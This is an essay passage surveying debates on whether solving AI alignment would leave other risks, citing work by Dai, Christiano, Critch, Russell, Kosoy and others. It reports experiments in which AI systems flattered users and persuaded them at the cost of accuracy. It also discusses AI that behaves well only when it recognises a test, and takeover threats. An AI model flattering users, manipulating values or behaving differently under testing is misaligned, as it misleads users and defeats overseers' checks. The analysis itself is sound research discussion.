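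Shah also argued that researchers who improve safety step by step, as AI becomes more capable, can leave this problem for later. Dai answered that they should at least acknowledge that it will need solving. Waiting is reasonable if AI learns to improve people's thinking before it learns to mislead them. Dai's point about measurement suggests the opposite order, because a company can count the people its AI has persuaded but has no comparable count of those it has made wiser.

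Christiano thought there was little disagreement about the basic claim. He agreed that some inputs make people behave badly, and that thinking well about values is much harder than manipulating them. But he thought the available solutions were quite different from those for security flaws in machine learning. He described his remaining disagreement with Dai as mild. It concerned how important each problem was and how much progress extra work would bring. He intended to keep working on intent alignment because he had spent years developing one approach to it, but that reason is specific to him and doesn't settle who should work on Dai's problems.

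Another commenter made a more fundamental objection. If Dai thinks it is wrong to corrupt people's values, an AI aligned with him will think so too and will not do it deliberately. It will also be much cleverer than Dai, so it should foresee any accidental corruption that he can. The commenter also doubted that a person's values could be mistaken, since there seems to be nothing to compare them with except the values themselves.

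Dai replied that other people may be less worried about corruption than he is, and under some approaches to alignment their AIs would be no more careful than they are. Even an AI that shares his concern could get stuck. It may face choices that his existing values do not settle, and it cannot ask him about them without describing unfamiliar possibilities in ways that might themselves corrupt him. A very cautious AI will do nothing or accept many poor outcomes because they seem safe, while a less cautious one may change him by mistake. Dai had no definite answer to whether values can be wrong, but he thought some were clearly more arbitrary than others. Values learned in childhood about familiar situations seem less arbitrary than values caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain, and he thought random answers to strange questions were more like the latter.

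Dai also admitted that he might be willing to manipulate people whose values were very likely wrong, especially if they were trying to manipulate him. An AI aligned with him might therefore attack other people's values as well as protect his own.

A different commenter put the objection as a dilemma. If people can never recognise when their values go wrong, they have no hope of solving the problem. If they can, as many people do with addiction to social media, their true values were never wrong. But people may recognise a mistake too late to correct it. A gambler may realise that gambling was a mistake only after losing the house, and a society that hands irreversible power to an AI may have no chance to act on its regret.

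Dai proposed in a companion post that AIs could learn from idealised people, who would live in a safe, familiar environment with their basic needs met. If real people's preferences moved away from those of the idealised people, the AI would treat the change as corruption and ignore it. Shah was sceptical because in many situations he would trust real people with something at stake more than idealised people reasoning from a distance. The proposal also gives up part of intent alignment, since the AI would sometimes refuse to do what its actual user wants. Shah hoped instead that training could make the humans who supervise AI more cautious and more humble about their own moral views.

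### Forgetting how to do things

People could also lose the ability to judge because they no longer need to learn, even if nobody changes their values. In *Human Compatible*, Russell estimates that the more than 100 billion people who have ever lived spent about a trillion years learning and teaching. Civilisation could continue only if each new generation learned how to run it. Machines that can run it by themselves remove that need. Russell compares the result to "The Machine Stops", a 1909 story by E. M. Forster, in which people depend on a machine that meets all their needs and gradually forget how it works, so nobody can repair it when it starts to break down.

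Russell expects well-designed machines to understand that people value their independence. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared such a machine to a parent who eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces. However, people may not want machines like that. Learning a skill takes years, and for any one person it may seem pointless if a machine already has the skill. But if everyone reasons this way, humanity loses its independence. Russell later added that people might deliberately design machines to be a little more helpful than the machines themselves would think wise.

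This is harder to fix than an ordinary design fault, because the intentions an AI is aligned with can conflict. A student who asks an AI to write an essay wants the essay, but may also want to become a better writer. The AI can satisfy the first wish by writing the essay or the second by refusing. If competing companies offer both kinds of AI, the one that writes essays will probably attract more students.

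To check whether machines were running things properly, enough people would have to spend years studying subjects such as accountancy or water treatment. They would be less likely to do this for pleasure than to play chess, which is still popular decades after a computer beat the world champion in 1997. People play chess because they enjoy it, and nothing serious depends on how well they play. Russell said in the interview that even scientific curiosity is a product of culture, and that grades, honours and Nobel prizes exist largely because societies have needed competent people. He thought these habits might decay very quickly once that need had gone.

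His solution is "cultural, not technical". People would have to learn to value ability and independence more, and comfort less. He accepts that this would mean changing human preferences on a global scale, possibly with the help of superintelligent machines. Anyone who shares Dai's worries should find that alarming, because AI would be used to change people's values deliberately, and whoever directed the change would have the power that Dai feared.

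### Experiments on flattery

Sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them, is the nearest thing to Dai's first problem that researchers have tested. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common it was in 11 leading models. They used an online forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and chose 2,000 posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the poster they were not at fault in 51 percent of cases.

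They then ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read either a flattering AI reply or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues had set up the AI either to flatter or not to, and afterwards asked participants to rate their views from 1 to 7:

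| Effect of the flattering AI, compared with the other AI | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects remained after Cheng and colleagues controlled for personality, age and attitudes to AI, which suggests that the risk extends beyond gullible people. The flattering AI also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may partly explain its effect.

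Participants trusted the flattering AI more, were more willing to use it again and rated the quality of its answers about 9 percent higher. This is some evidence against Shah's hope that people would notice when something was distorting their judgment. It also creates a problem for alignment, because developers train models partly on users' ratings, which may teach the models to flatter. People who ask for advice usually want an honest outside view, so one could call flattery a simple alignment failure, but a developer who relied on ratings to learn what users want would conclude that they want flattery.

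Both experiments compared a flattering AI with a more critical one, so part of the difference may come from the critical AI making people doubt themselves. They also measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not whether anyone later apologised. The later version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), includes three experiments with 2,405 participants and reports that even one conversation with a flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility.

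### Experiments on persuasion

A much larger study is relevant to Dai's second problem. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds about one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

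The study shows how an attacker could use the easy measurement that Dai described. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, they had the persuading model write at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased the average change of opinion by 2.3 points among the openly available models they tested. It raised the effect of one small model from about 6 points to 9, enough to match a much larger commercial model from 2024. The method added only about 0.6 points for models from leading companies, perhaps because their replies varied less.

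Telling the models to use facts and evidence made them more persuasive than any other instruction the researchers tried, including instructions to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Giving the models personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average. The most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by an estimated 16 points, or 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants a month later, about 40 percent of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

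More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Choosing replies for their predicted persuasiveness reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points among the open models. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people, since telling one model to make things up produced more false claims but no significant increase in persuasion. The models persuaded people by giving them a lot of information, and they made more mistakes when they gave more of it. This fits Dai's fear that a system could end up offering persuasive but wrong arguments without anyone intending it, although these models were trying to persuade people and his first problem concerns an AI that is trying to help.

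The results cover opinions about policy, which are probably easier to change than basic values. The participants were also paid, and people may be much less willing to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with an AI in their own time.

Participants had no AI of their own to help them resist, but part of the study suggests how such a defence might work. The researchers had an AI with web search rate the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. A personal AI could therefore warn its user about many false claims. But 81 percent of the persuaders' claims were accurate, so removing only the false ones would leave most of the persuasion in place. To do more, the AI would have to decide when a selection of true facts is misleading, and Dai expected this distinction between manipulation and useful information to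 be very hard to draw.

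## Which leftover problems did these writers neglect?

Between 2018 and 2020, writers gave some of the problems that might remain after alignment more attention than others. Several listed the ways AI could go badly, so we can compare their lists to see which dangers most of them raised and which hardly any did.

### Dai's list and Garfinkel's four kinds

The longest list is Dai's *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* (2019). Dai spent a couple of hours writing down every source of existential risk from AI he could think of, and asked readers what he had missed. Many entries concern misalignment, but others do not depend on it. People in control of AI might cause vast suffering before they had matured morally. They might also lock in their present idea of what is good, so that nobody could later improve on it.

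Garfinkel, in the talk *Potential Existential Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the concerns into four kinds. One is instability, in which AI makes war, social collapse or terrorism more likely. Another is a "bad attractor state", a set of institutions or values that competition pushes societies towards, whether or not people would choose it. Garfinkel's evidence is that societies with similar technology tend to have similar institutions. Farming societies were usually hierarchical and often used forced labour, and the change from foraging to farming arguably reduced average welfare and freedom for a very long time. Industrialisation arguably increased both. Given this mixed record, he saw no reason to assume that an AI revolution would be good for people.

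Lock-in of contingencies is almost the reverse of a bad attractor state, because it starts with an accident of history. The American Constitution and the internet's technical standards could easily have been different, but they have lasted. Some equally accidental feature of the world might become permanent around the time human-level AI arrives. Garfinkel's remaining kind is technical failure, in which a system is incompetent or misaligned. Solving alignment would directly prevent misalignment, but not incompetence or the other three kinds.

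The table compares these two lists with five other works. "Central" means the author presents a problem as one of the main dangers, "mentioned" means the author discusses it briefly, and "absent" means it gets at most a stray remark. Dai's column includes additions up to the end of 2020, by which time Daniel Kokotajlo had joined him as coauthor to keep the list updated. In that column, a problem counts as central if at least three entries concern it. Critch's column covers his November 2020 post and the report he wrote with Krueger. The columns for Russell and Ord cover *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice*.

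| Problem | Dafoe | OpenAI's Charter | Dai | Garfinkel | Russell | Ord | Critch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Repression or concentrated power | Central | Central | Mentioned | Central | Central | Central | Mentioned |
| War between great powers | Central | Absent | Absent | Central | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
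| Racing at the expense of safety | Central | Central | Central | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned | Central |
| Unequal gains and lost jobs | Central | Central | Absent | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Harm from competing or interacting systems | Central | Absent | Central | Central | Mentioned | Mentioned | Central |
| Damage to human judgment | Mentioned | Absent | Central | Absent | Central | Mentioned | Central |
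| Lock-in | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Central | Absent | Central | Mentioned |
| Seizure of power by a developer's leaders | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Moral status of digital minds | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Central | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Interests of poorer countries | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
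| Harms already occurring | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Settlement of space | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Absent |

Concentrated power is the only problem in the first eight rows that all seven raised. Only one of the 35 entries in the last five rows, Garfinkel's on digital minds, is "central".

These marks involve some judgment, and they measure how much attention a problem received, not how important it is. A danger that everybody mentions may still be unlikely. The works also differ greatly in length. OpenAI's Charter fits on about a page, so an omission there means less than one in a book. Writers can also leave out a serious problem by oversight. Dai left concentration of power off his original list and added it about three months later, in June 2019. Until August 2021, the list had no entry on AI that helps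 many people build weapons of mass destruction.

The seven columns also aren't independent opinions, and people who read the same drafts are likely to overlook the same problems. Dafoe thanked Ord and Garfinkel for their help with his agenda. Garfinkel cites Dafoe when he warns of a lasting shift towards totalitarianism, so their two "central" marks are partly one judgment counted twice. The reader who suggested Dai's entry about many humans and many AIs said he thought Critch had already talked about it, and Critch worked at the Berkeley centre that Russell founded.

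### What seemed to be missing at the time

In his Cambridge lecture *Artificial Intelligence Risks* on March 1, 2018, Shahar Avin (2018) suggested that the literature lacked work on long-term malicious use of AI. He divided the subject into accidents and malicious use, and each of those into near term and long term. He cited published work for three of the four combinations, including the report he had just written with Brundage on near-term malicious use and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on long-term accidents, but he put only a sad face under long-term malicious use.

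Avin's last slide did list topics he thought belonged there: race dynamics, the distribution of power, ubiquitous surveillance, and the use of AI to predict people and design rules that steer them. The gap was slightly smaller than the sad face suggests, since Armstrong and colleagues had published their race model in 2013. Racing also fits badly under malicious use, because a developer can cut corners without wishing anyone harm. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a separate category for such cases, structural risk.

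Dafoe's agenda appeared that August and dealt with most of Avin's topics, but Dafoe still saw gaps. He called the risks that emerge from many agents competing and cooperating "relatively neglected". He also wrote that the part of his agenda on ideal institutions for governing AI was the least developed, both in the document and among people in the field. Few people worked in the field, and his own centre had a core team of five full-time researchers, according to GovAI's annual report for 2018.

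In November 2020 Critch tried to put numbers on neglect. He scored ten areas of AI research from 0 to 10 for 2015, 2020 and 2030, the last being a forecast. Four of the areas concern several people or several AI systems:

| Research area | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training several AI agents together | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Fairness of automated decisions | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (group decisions) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
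| Accountability for the effects of AI | 8 | 7 | 5 |

By comparison, he gave preference learning, which helps an AI work out what a person wants, only 1 for 2020. But the three areas that involve several humans average only slightly higher for that year (5) than the four that pair one human with one AI (4). The highest score, 8, went to the theory of how a single agent makes decisions.

Critch called the scores "entirely subjective" and said he gave them with "essentially zero deference" to other researchers. The scores measure how much technical progress an area has made compared with how much he thinks it needs, so two people who agree about the amount of research could give very different scores. For example, Critch gave the study of human-robot interaction a 4 for 2020, but said he would have given it a 3 if he had judged only how small the field was.

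He had a practical reason to care about technical neglect. Neglected research can become a political obstacle even when the public wants a law, because legislators are reluctant to demand something that engineers say is impossible. If researchers are ten years away from a method for holding companies accountable for their AI, a company can dismiss a demand for accountability as unrealistic. That excuse is much less convincing once the method exists.

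### Dafoe's defence

In his preface, Dafoe answered in advance some complaints about omissions. He said he focused on extreme risks, partly because they are often more urgent to anticipate and markets are less likely to deal with them. He also wrote that his agenda was not "close to comprehensive" and might give some topics too little space because he lacked the expertise. He invited specialists to write short reviews of neglected topics.

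Critch and Krueger similarly wrote that leaving out other social issues was not a judgment of their importance. They limited their report to human extinction partly because it is easier to agree on what counts as extinction than on what counts as a bad future. They therefore left out futures in which people survive but do not flourish, along with dangerous technologies that AI might help invent.

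Dafoe chose to concentrate on extreme risks, which is a good reason for saying little about biased software. But a coup by an AI company or the mistreatment of billions of digital minds would also be an extreme risk, so that choice does not explain why he gave them so little space.

### A developer that takes over

OpenAI's Charter of 2018 contains the earliest hint of concern about a developer's own people. In it, the company promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders that could "compromise broad benefit". It therefore accepted that insiders might want something different from everyone else. But rules about conflicts of interest usually deal with ordinary temptations, such as money, and a leader trying to take over a country could ignore them. Dai came closer to describing this danger in June 2019, when he added that the economics of AGI might concentrate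 power among the humans who oversee it.

Dafoe treated a related possibility as a potential way to end an AI race. He asked whether one or several of the racers could "stabilise" the world on their own by preventing anyone from building world-destroying technology. A developer with that much power could also rule the world. Dafoe recognised that any such arrangement would need careful design to avoid becoming totalitarian, but he did not include a takeover by the winner among his four main dangers.

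Critch argued in 2020 that society treated technology companies as "black boxes". Most drug companies could not legally develop a synthetic virus without certification, and those that could had to follow standard safety procedures and accept outside audits. An AI company could develop something just as dangerous in private without comparable rules. Critch was mainly worried about dangerous technology, but such audits would also make it harder for an executive to plan a coup in secret.

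Many of these writers knew the developers well, which may be one reason for the neglect. Dafoe's warmest thanks went to a group that included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and some of the other writers worked for AI companies or took their money. Another possible reason is that no company in 2018 seemed close to having an AI that could overthrow a government. Forethought published its detailed study of such coups only in 2025. By June 2026, the first principle in OpenAI's public policy agenda was a promise to resist the technology's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". The worry has evidently become respectable, but the promise is not evidence that the company's leaders would accept limits on themselves.

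### Digital minds

A digital mind is a computer system with experiences that matter morally, such as pleasure or suffering. Nobody knows whether AI systems can have such experiences. If they can, intent alignment doesn't settle how people should treat them. It might also hide the problem, because a system built to do only what its operator wants may never object to its treatment.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's 2018 principles for a world with superintelligence included preventing the mistreatment of digital minds and coordinating decisions about how many new beings to create. Dafoe's agenda lists eleven of their principles but leaves out these two.

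Dai included "mind crime", which is unintentional harm by an AI to beings it simulates. Suppose a city asks an aligned AI to predict how residents would react to a flood. The AI might simulate the residents in so much detail that the simulated people would feel real fear and pain. The AI would have done what the city wanted, and the city might never learn about the suffering.

One of Garfinkel's two reasons for concern was competition. Suppose a digital worker earns $10 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. Anyone who can copy it has a reason to keep doing so until the supply of copies pushes the wage down to about $1. At that wage, only the most productive designs can cover their running costs, and those designs might leave no room for experiences that people would consider valuable. Narrowly specialised systems might even replace generally intelligent ones, and general intelligence may be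 necessary for having morally relevant experiences at all.

Garfinkel's other reason is lock-in. If digital minds eventually succeed humanity, the people who design them will have more control over the values and other traits of future generations than any parent could. Small differences might last a very long time. Given humanity's "very questionable moral track record", he saw no obvious reason to expect people to choose well.

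The fullest early treatment is *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, which Carl Shulman and Bostrom wrote in 2020. They argued that some digital minds might get far more well-being than a human from the same resources, and might multiply much faster. Giving every mind an equal vote and claim on resources could then leave humans with very little. But ignoring the digital minds' interests could be a terrible wrong, so they looked for arrangements under which both humans and digital minds could do well.

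### Poorer countries and people already harmed

Dafoe wrote that AI would probably increase inequality between countries, and that countries without an AI industry feared being shut out of the most profitable work. But he used Canada as his example when he asked whether a country outside the main centres of AI could keep the returns on its own investment. A country without reliable electricity or universities that train AI researchers faces a much harder problem than Canada does.

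The best early exceptions are the principle of universal benefit, which Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn proposed in 2018, and the Windfall Clause. Both would send money to people in countries that had no part in developing AI, but would do much less to give those countries' governments a say in whether companies build AI or how they use it.

Present harms appear in several of these works, but often to illustrate something else. Dafoe describes how Google's photo service labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, and how Google responded by removing the label. He uses the case to argue that engineers cannot protect people from powerful AI with one-off repairs. Garfinkel uses a policing program that treats some groups unfairly to explain misalignment. Neither discusses what anyone owes the people affected.

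Critch and Krueger made a better connection between the present and the future by suggesting that problems of fairness, accountability and transparency could become matters of human survival once AI is powerful enough. Work on those problems today could then help both now and later. Russell gave present harms more attention than most of these writers did, particularly the effects of social media.

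Other researchers did work on these harms. Critch lowered his neglect score for fairness from 7 in 2015 to 3 in 2020 because many other researchers had taken it up. Somebody deciding what to work on in 2020 had good reason to consider the total amount of research on a problem, including research by people outside this circle. Few people anywhere were working on digital minds or coups by AI companies, so neglect of those problems can't be excused in the same way.

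### Space, and a list from 2025

Ord was the main exception to these writers' neglect of space settlement. He ended *The Precipice* with a chapter on humanity's potential, including how far people might spread through the universe. He presented this mainly as a reason to avoid extinction, and said much less about who would own what they found.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats ownership as a problem that could arrive soon. It argues that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, so people would face one hard-to-reverse decision after another. One danger is a race to grab resources beyond Earth. Alignment could make such a race easier to start, because a country or company could send obedient machines to claim asteroids or planets long before people could follow. If the first claims lasted,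 an early lead on Earth could become a permanent advantage.

MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss ten "grand challenges":

- AI takeover
- highly destructive technologies
- concentration of power
- lock-in of values
- AI agents and digital minds
- the governance of space
- new competitive pressures
- damage to people's ability to form accurate beliefs
- abundance
- unknown unknowns

Someone had listed most of these topics by 2020. Even the last had a precedent, since a commenter had suggested that Dai add "something we haven't thought of". The main change is in emphasis. Digital minds and space now have their own headings, and the summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts a takeover "by whoever controls superintelligence" alongside a takeover by AI. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, a later research agenda, also lists AI rights and decisions about space as problems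 to work on.

None of the ten headings mentions poorer countries or people whom AI has already harmed, although sharing abundance would affect both. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse come from much the same circle as the writers of 2018–2020, so their list is not an independent check on the earlier ones. People outside that circle, including people in poorer countries and those AI has already harmed, would probably have put different problems first.

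## How strongly do the arguments show that alignment is not enough?

One plausible case is enough to show that solving alignment would not guarantee a good outcome. Every AI system could obey its controller, and one of those controllers could be a dictator with a robot army. Hardly anyone in this debate denies that this could happen. Filan wrote in a comment on Critch's November 2020 post that if the classic arguments about misaligned AI are right, solving alignment is necessary for humanity's safety but not sufficient.

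However, "not sufficient" is a weak claim. It would be true whether the problems left after alignment carried a risk of one in a million or one in three. Anyone deciding what to work on needs a rough idea of how large that risk is and how much aligned AI would reduce it.

"Necessary" is a stronger claim, because a single plausible route to a good outcome without alignment would refute it.

### How much risk would remain?

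In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years from each of several sources:

| Source | Chance |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other foreseen human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
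| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

Unaligned AI is by far the largest risk. If the risks are independent, removing it would roughly halve the total, from 1 in 6 to about 1 in 12.

Much of that half may have nothing to do with AI. Ord has no separate entry for harm from aligned AI, so a permanent AI-backed dictatorship would have to fall under the foreseen or unforeseen human-made risks. Even if AI caused all the risk in those two categories, the total would be only about 5 percent, half his figure for unaligned AI.

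AI could also increase the risks in the other rows, for instance by helping someone design a virus. Ord calls something that raises the chance of catastrophe indirectly an "existential risk factor". Dafoe argued in 2020 that a risk factor can matter as much as a direct cause, just as policies to reduce smoking can do more against cancer than investing in chemotherapy. He suggested that AI might unsettle nuclear deterrence, or make democracies worse at discussing their problems and so less able to handle any other danger. But aligned AI could also reduce some of the risks, for example by speeding up work on vaccines. Ord's numbers are one philosopher's judgment and don't establish which effect would be larger.

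Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett put a related question to AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and published the results in 2021. They invited 135 people and received 75 responses. The respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then estimate how likely each of these explanations was:

- One AI system with hostile goals quickly became able to dominate the world.
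- Training accidentally produced several AIs that sought influence, and they failed catastrophically once they were capable enough.
- AIs pursued goals that were easy to measure instead of what people cared about, and people permanently lost some of their influence over the future.
- AI made a war between humans much worse, or caused one that would not otherwise have happened.
- Somebody deliberately misused AI outside such a war.
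- Something else happened.

The median estimate was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the first five and 20 percent for "something else". The first three all involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave them a combined probability of 50 percent. This suggests that many specialists thought a large part of the danger lay elsewhere. Less than half the risk might remain if alignment were solved, though, because "something else" could include other kinds of misalignment. The survey also asked only about shares of the risk, not its total size, so half the risk could be 1 percent if the total is 2 percent, or 20 percent if the total is 40 percent.

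Respondents also disagreed more than the similar medians suggest. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 percent or more, while 89 percent of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10 percent or less. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant answering at random. Most of the "something else" scenarios that people described had never appeared in public, so outsiders had not been able to criticise them.

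In 2019 Christiano gave a general reason to doubt that there are many very large dangers. If 100 separate problems each destroyed 10 percent of the future's expected value, less than one part in 30,000 would be left, so any particular problem is unlikely to be that bad. He was talking about misalignment, but the argument applies equally to each problem that would remain after alignment is solved. One reader objected that the future might really be that bleak. Another answered that people should plan mainly for worlds in which their efforts can still achieve something, which may be good advice but isn't evidence that we live in such a world.

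### Would aligned AI solve the rest?

None of these figures measures how much the other dangers would shrink if people had aligned AI to help with them. Christiano raised this point soon after Critch published the post in which he called alignment research generally unhelpful for preventing an existential catastrophe. Critch replied in 2021.

Christiano began with the direct case for alignment. Very capable AI systems may try to do things that nobody wants, and this is less likely if developers can control what their systems try to do. He asked which step Critch rejected. Critch might think that developers would gain this control anyway, that they would wait for it before releasing anything, or that other risks were much larger.

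Christiano then described how the world might handle many aligned systems by default. Firms and governments could use aligned AI just as individuals can. Systems that represented individuals could take part in markets and democracies. If society became too complicated for people to follow, their AIs could follow it for them and act on their behalf. On this view, governing many systems is mostly a matter of making each one serve its user well and doing the ordinary work of improving institutions. Christiano considered the institutional work extremely important, but he did not expect it to look like AI research or think computer scientists were the best people to do it.

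Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everyone's ability to act might only hasten a destructive outcome, so he wanted systems that outsiders could inspect. He conceded that a very well aligned AI might make itself easier to inspect, since its users would be better off in a stable society. But he thought developers had to make systems easy to inspect from the start to get existential risk below about 3 percent or 1 percent. He thought the most likely source of an existential failure was problems other than the misalignment of individual systems.

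Christiano's argument works much better for outcomes that nobody wants, such as an accidental war, than for outcomes that somebody wants, such as a coup. Everyone has a reason to use their AI to help prevent an accidental war, and the main obstacles are trust and enforcement. But a general planning a coup gets the same quality of help from AI as the people who want to stop him, and he may get it earlier.

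Timing matters in other cases too. If AI learns to design weapons years before it can help negotiate a treaty, aligned AI may make the world more dangerous before making it safer. Christiano took this problem into account. He ranked research on making AI relatively better at tasks that help guide society among the most important work other than alignment. That research would matter less if alignment alone ensured that AI got better at those tasks first.

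According to Bergal, Christiano's test of success in 2019 was whether humans left the next generation of intelligences at least as well placed as humans had been. This test makes alignment look closer to sufficient, because people today would not have to solve every later problem. They would still have to avoid passing on a world in ruins or under a permanent dictatorship.

Another commenter asked why people should put all their hopes on alignment when work on governing many systems was so neglected. Christiano answered that he wasn't recommending this. He wanted to understand why Critch thought the governance work was much more important even before accounting for its neglect. Shah, who summarised the post for his newsletter, thought the disagreement was mainly about the size of different risks. He was much more optimistic than Critch about how well society would govern AI by default.

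### Kosoy's three outcomes

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, offered a clearer way to compare the two kinds of work. Under Critch's post, she distinguished "atomic" alignment, which is the ability to align one system with one user, from "social" alignment, which is the ability to align all AI systems together with society as a whole. Depending on how fast each improves compared with AI's capabilities, she saw three main outcomes:

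- **A.** Atomic alignment falls behind. Powerful AI serves nobody, and the future contains almost nothing of value to humans.
- **B.** Atomic alignment keeps up, but social alignment does not. AI serves a small minority, which takes absolute power and abuses it. Different factions may also go to war.
- **C.** Both keep up, and AI serves everyone.

Kosoy thought C was better than B and B was arguably better than A, although she could imagine a version of B worse than A. Which kind of alignment deserves more work depends on how fast each would improve anyway, how difficult each is, whether one requires the other, and how bad B is for people outside the elite.

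She attached no numbers to this, but a small calculation shows how much the last factor matters. Let A be worth 0, C be worth 1 and B be worth *b*. If atomic alignment succeeds with probability *p*, and social alignment then succeeds with probability *q*, the expected value of the future is

*p* × [*q* + (1 − *q*) × *b*].

Suppose *p* is 80 percent and *q* is 50 percent. If life under the elite is half as good as outcome C, raising *p* by ten percentage points adds 0.075, while raising *q* by ten points adds only 0.04. If life under the elite is a tenth as good, the gains are 0.055 and 0.072, so working on social alignment does more good. This comparison assumes that a ten-point gain takes the same effort in each case. Two people could therefore agree about every probability and still choose different work, because only one of them thinks life under the elite would be tolerable.

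Kosoy was not convinced that social alignment should be the main focus, and asked for arguments about these quantities. Critch answered with a follow-up post describing how AI-driven processes could lead to extinction without any single system being responsible. He said such processes made up most of his probability of extinction from AI. His stories make the danger easier to picture, but they are weak evidence of how likely it is.

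Christiano asked how technical research could prevent outcome B, and why a group far ahead of everyone else would use a method that shared its power. Kosoy's answer depended on how the power of AI grows with investment. If only the largest project gets a very powerful AI, either the AI's design must be democratic or an extremely secure system must control who can use it. If there are many powerful AIs, but far fewer than there are people, she expected a free market to lead to B, as companies and governments used their capital to gain power until nobody else mattered. She thought only regulation could then spread access to AI. If people's personal AIs together were at least as powerful as those of companies and governments, making the personal AIs good at cooperating might be enough. In the first two cases, somebody with power has to accept limits on it, so research can supply a method but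 cannot make anyone use it.

### Does safety research only speed up release?

Critch thinks that easier alignment leads developers to release AI systems sooner. For this reason, he also gave only 1 out of 10 for preventing an existential catastrophe to research on out-of-distribution robustness, which is an AI's ability to work reliably in situations unlike those it trained on.

A company might score its AI's reliability out of 100, improve it by one point a month and release the AI at 90. A new method that immediately adds six points would bring the release forward by six months. The AI would still score 90 at release, and society would have had less time to prepare.

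Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. Suppose the company releases its AI when the scores for reliability and speed add up to 160. The new method might lead it to release a system that scores 94 for reliability and 66 for speed, instead of 90 and 70. The research would then make the released AI safer as well as change the release date.

Critch replied in 2021 that reliability matters so much in real decisions about release that one can roughly treat it as the only factor. He doubted that the research did much directly for humanity's long-term future, but he didn't oppose it and thought it taught people useful skills.

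His assumption is most believable for faults that a company can measure. If an AI often deletes customers' files, the company will delay its release until it stops. But a company cannot hold back a product because of a fault that its tests don't reveal, so a method that removes hidden faults makes the released AI safer without necessarily changing the release date. The most dangerous kinds of misalignment may be hidden, since a capable system could behave well whenever it recognised a test. A commenter called Nisan made a related objection. Nisan would have accepted Critch's claim if passing a company's own review and triggering no immediate lawsuits meant that an AI was safe enough not to end the world, but thought this was probably false.

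Nisan also pointed out that social alignment may depend on atomic alignment. To build an AI that helps two people write a contract under rules set by a third, engineers first need to know how to make an AI do what a person wants. Careless alignment might not be good enough to build such an AI.

### Is alignment necessary?

People could avoid the need for alignment by not building AI that is dangerous when misaligned. According to Shah's summary of Christiano's 2019 interview, even a proof that alignment is impossible would help, because nobody wants to build an AI that will turn on them. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed some of their training to improve safety after a series of misalignment incidents. Some researchers and industry leaders also wanted to slow AI development as a whole.

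A temporary slowdown gives researchers more time to solve alignment, so it does not replace alignment. Restraint could replace it only by binding every country and company for as long as anyone could build dangerous AI. This would require something like the surveillance and global governance that Bostrom considered for weapons anyone could make.

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a less drastic alternative in 2019. He expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each superhuman at a narrow task such as translation or chip design, rather than as a single superintelligent agent with its own goals. He thought such services would be easier to make safe. If he was right, the world could get most of the benefits of a general superintelligence without having to align one.

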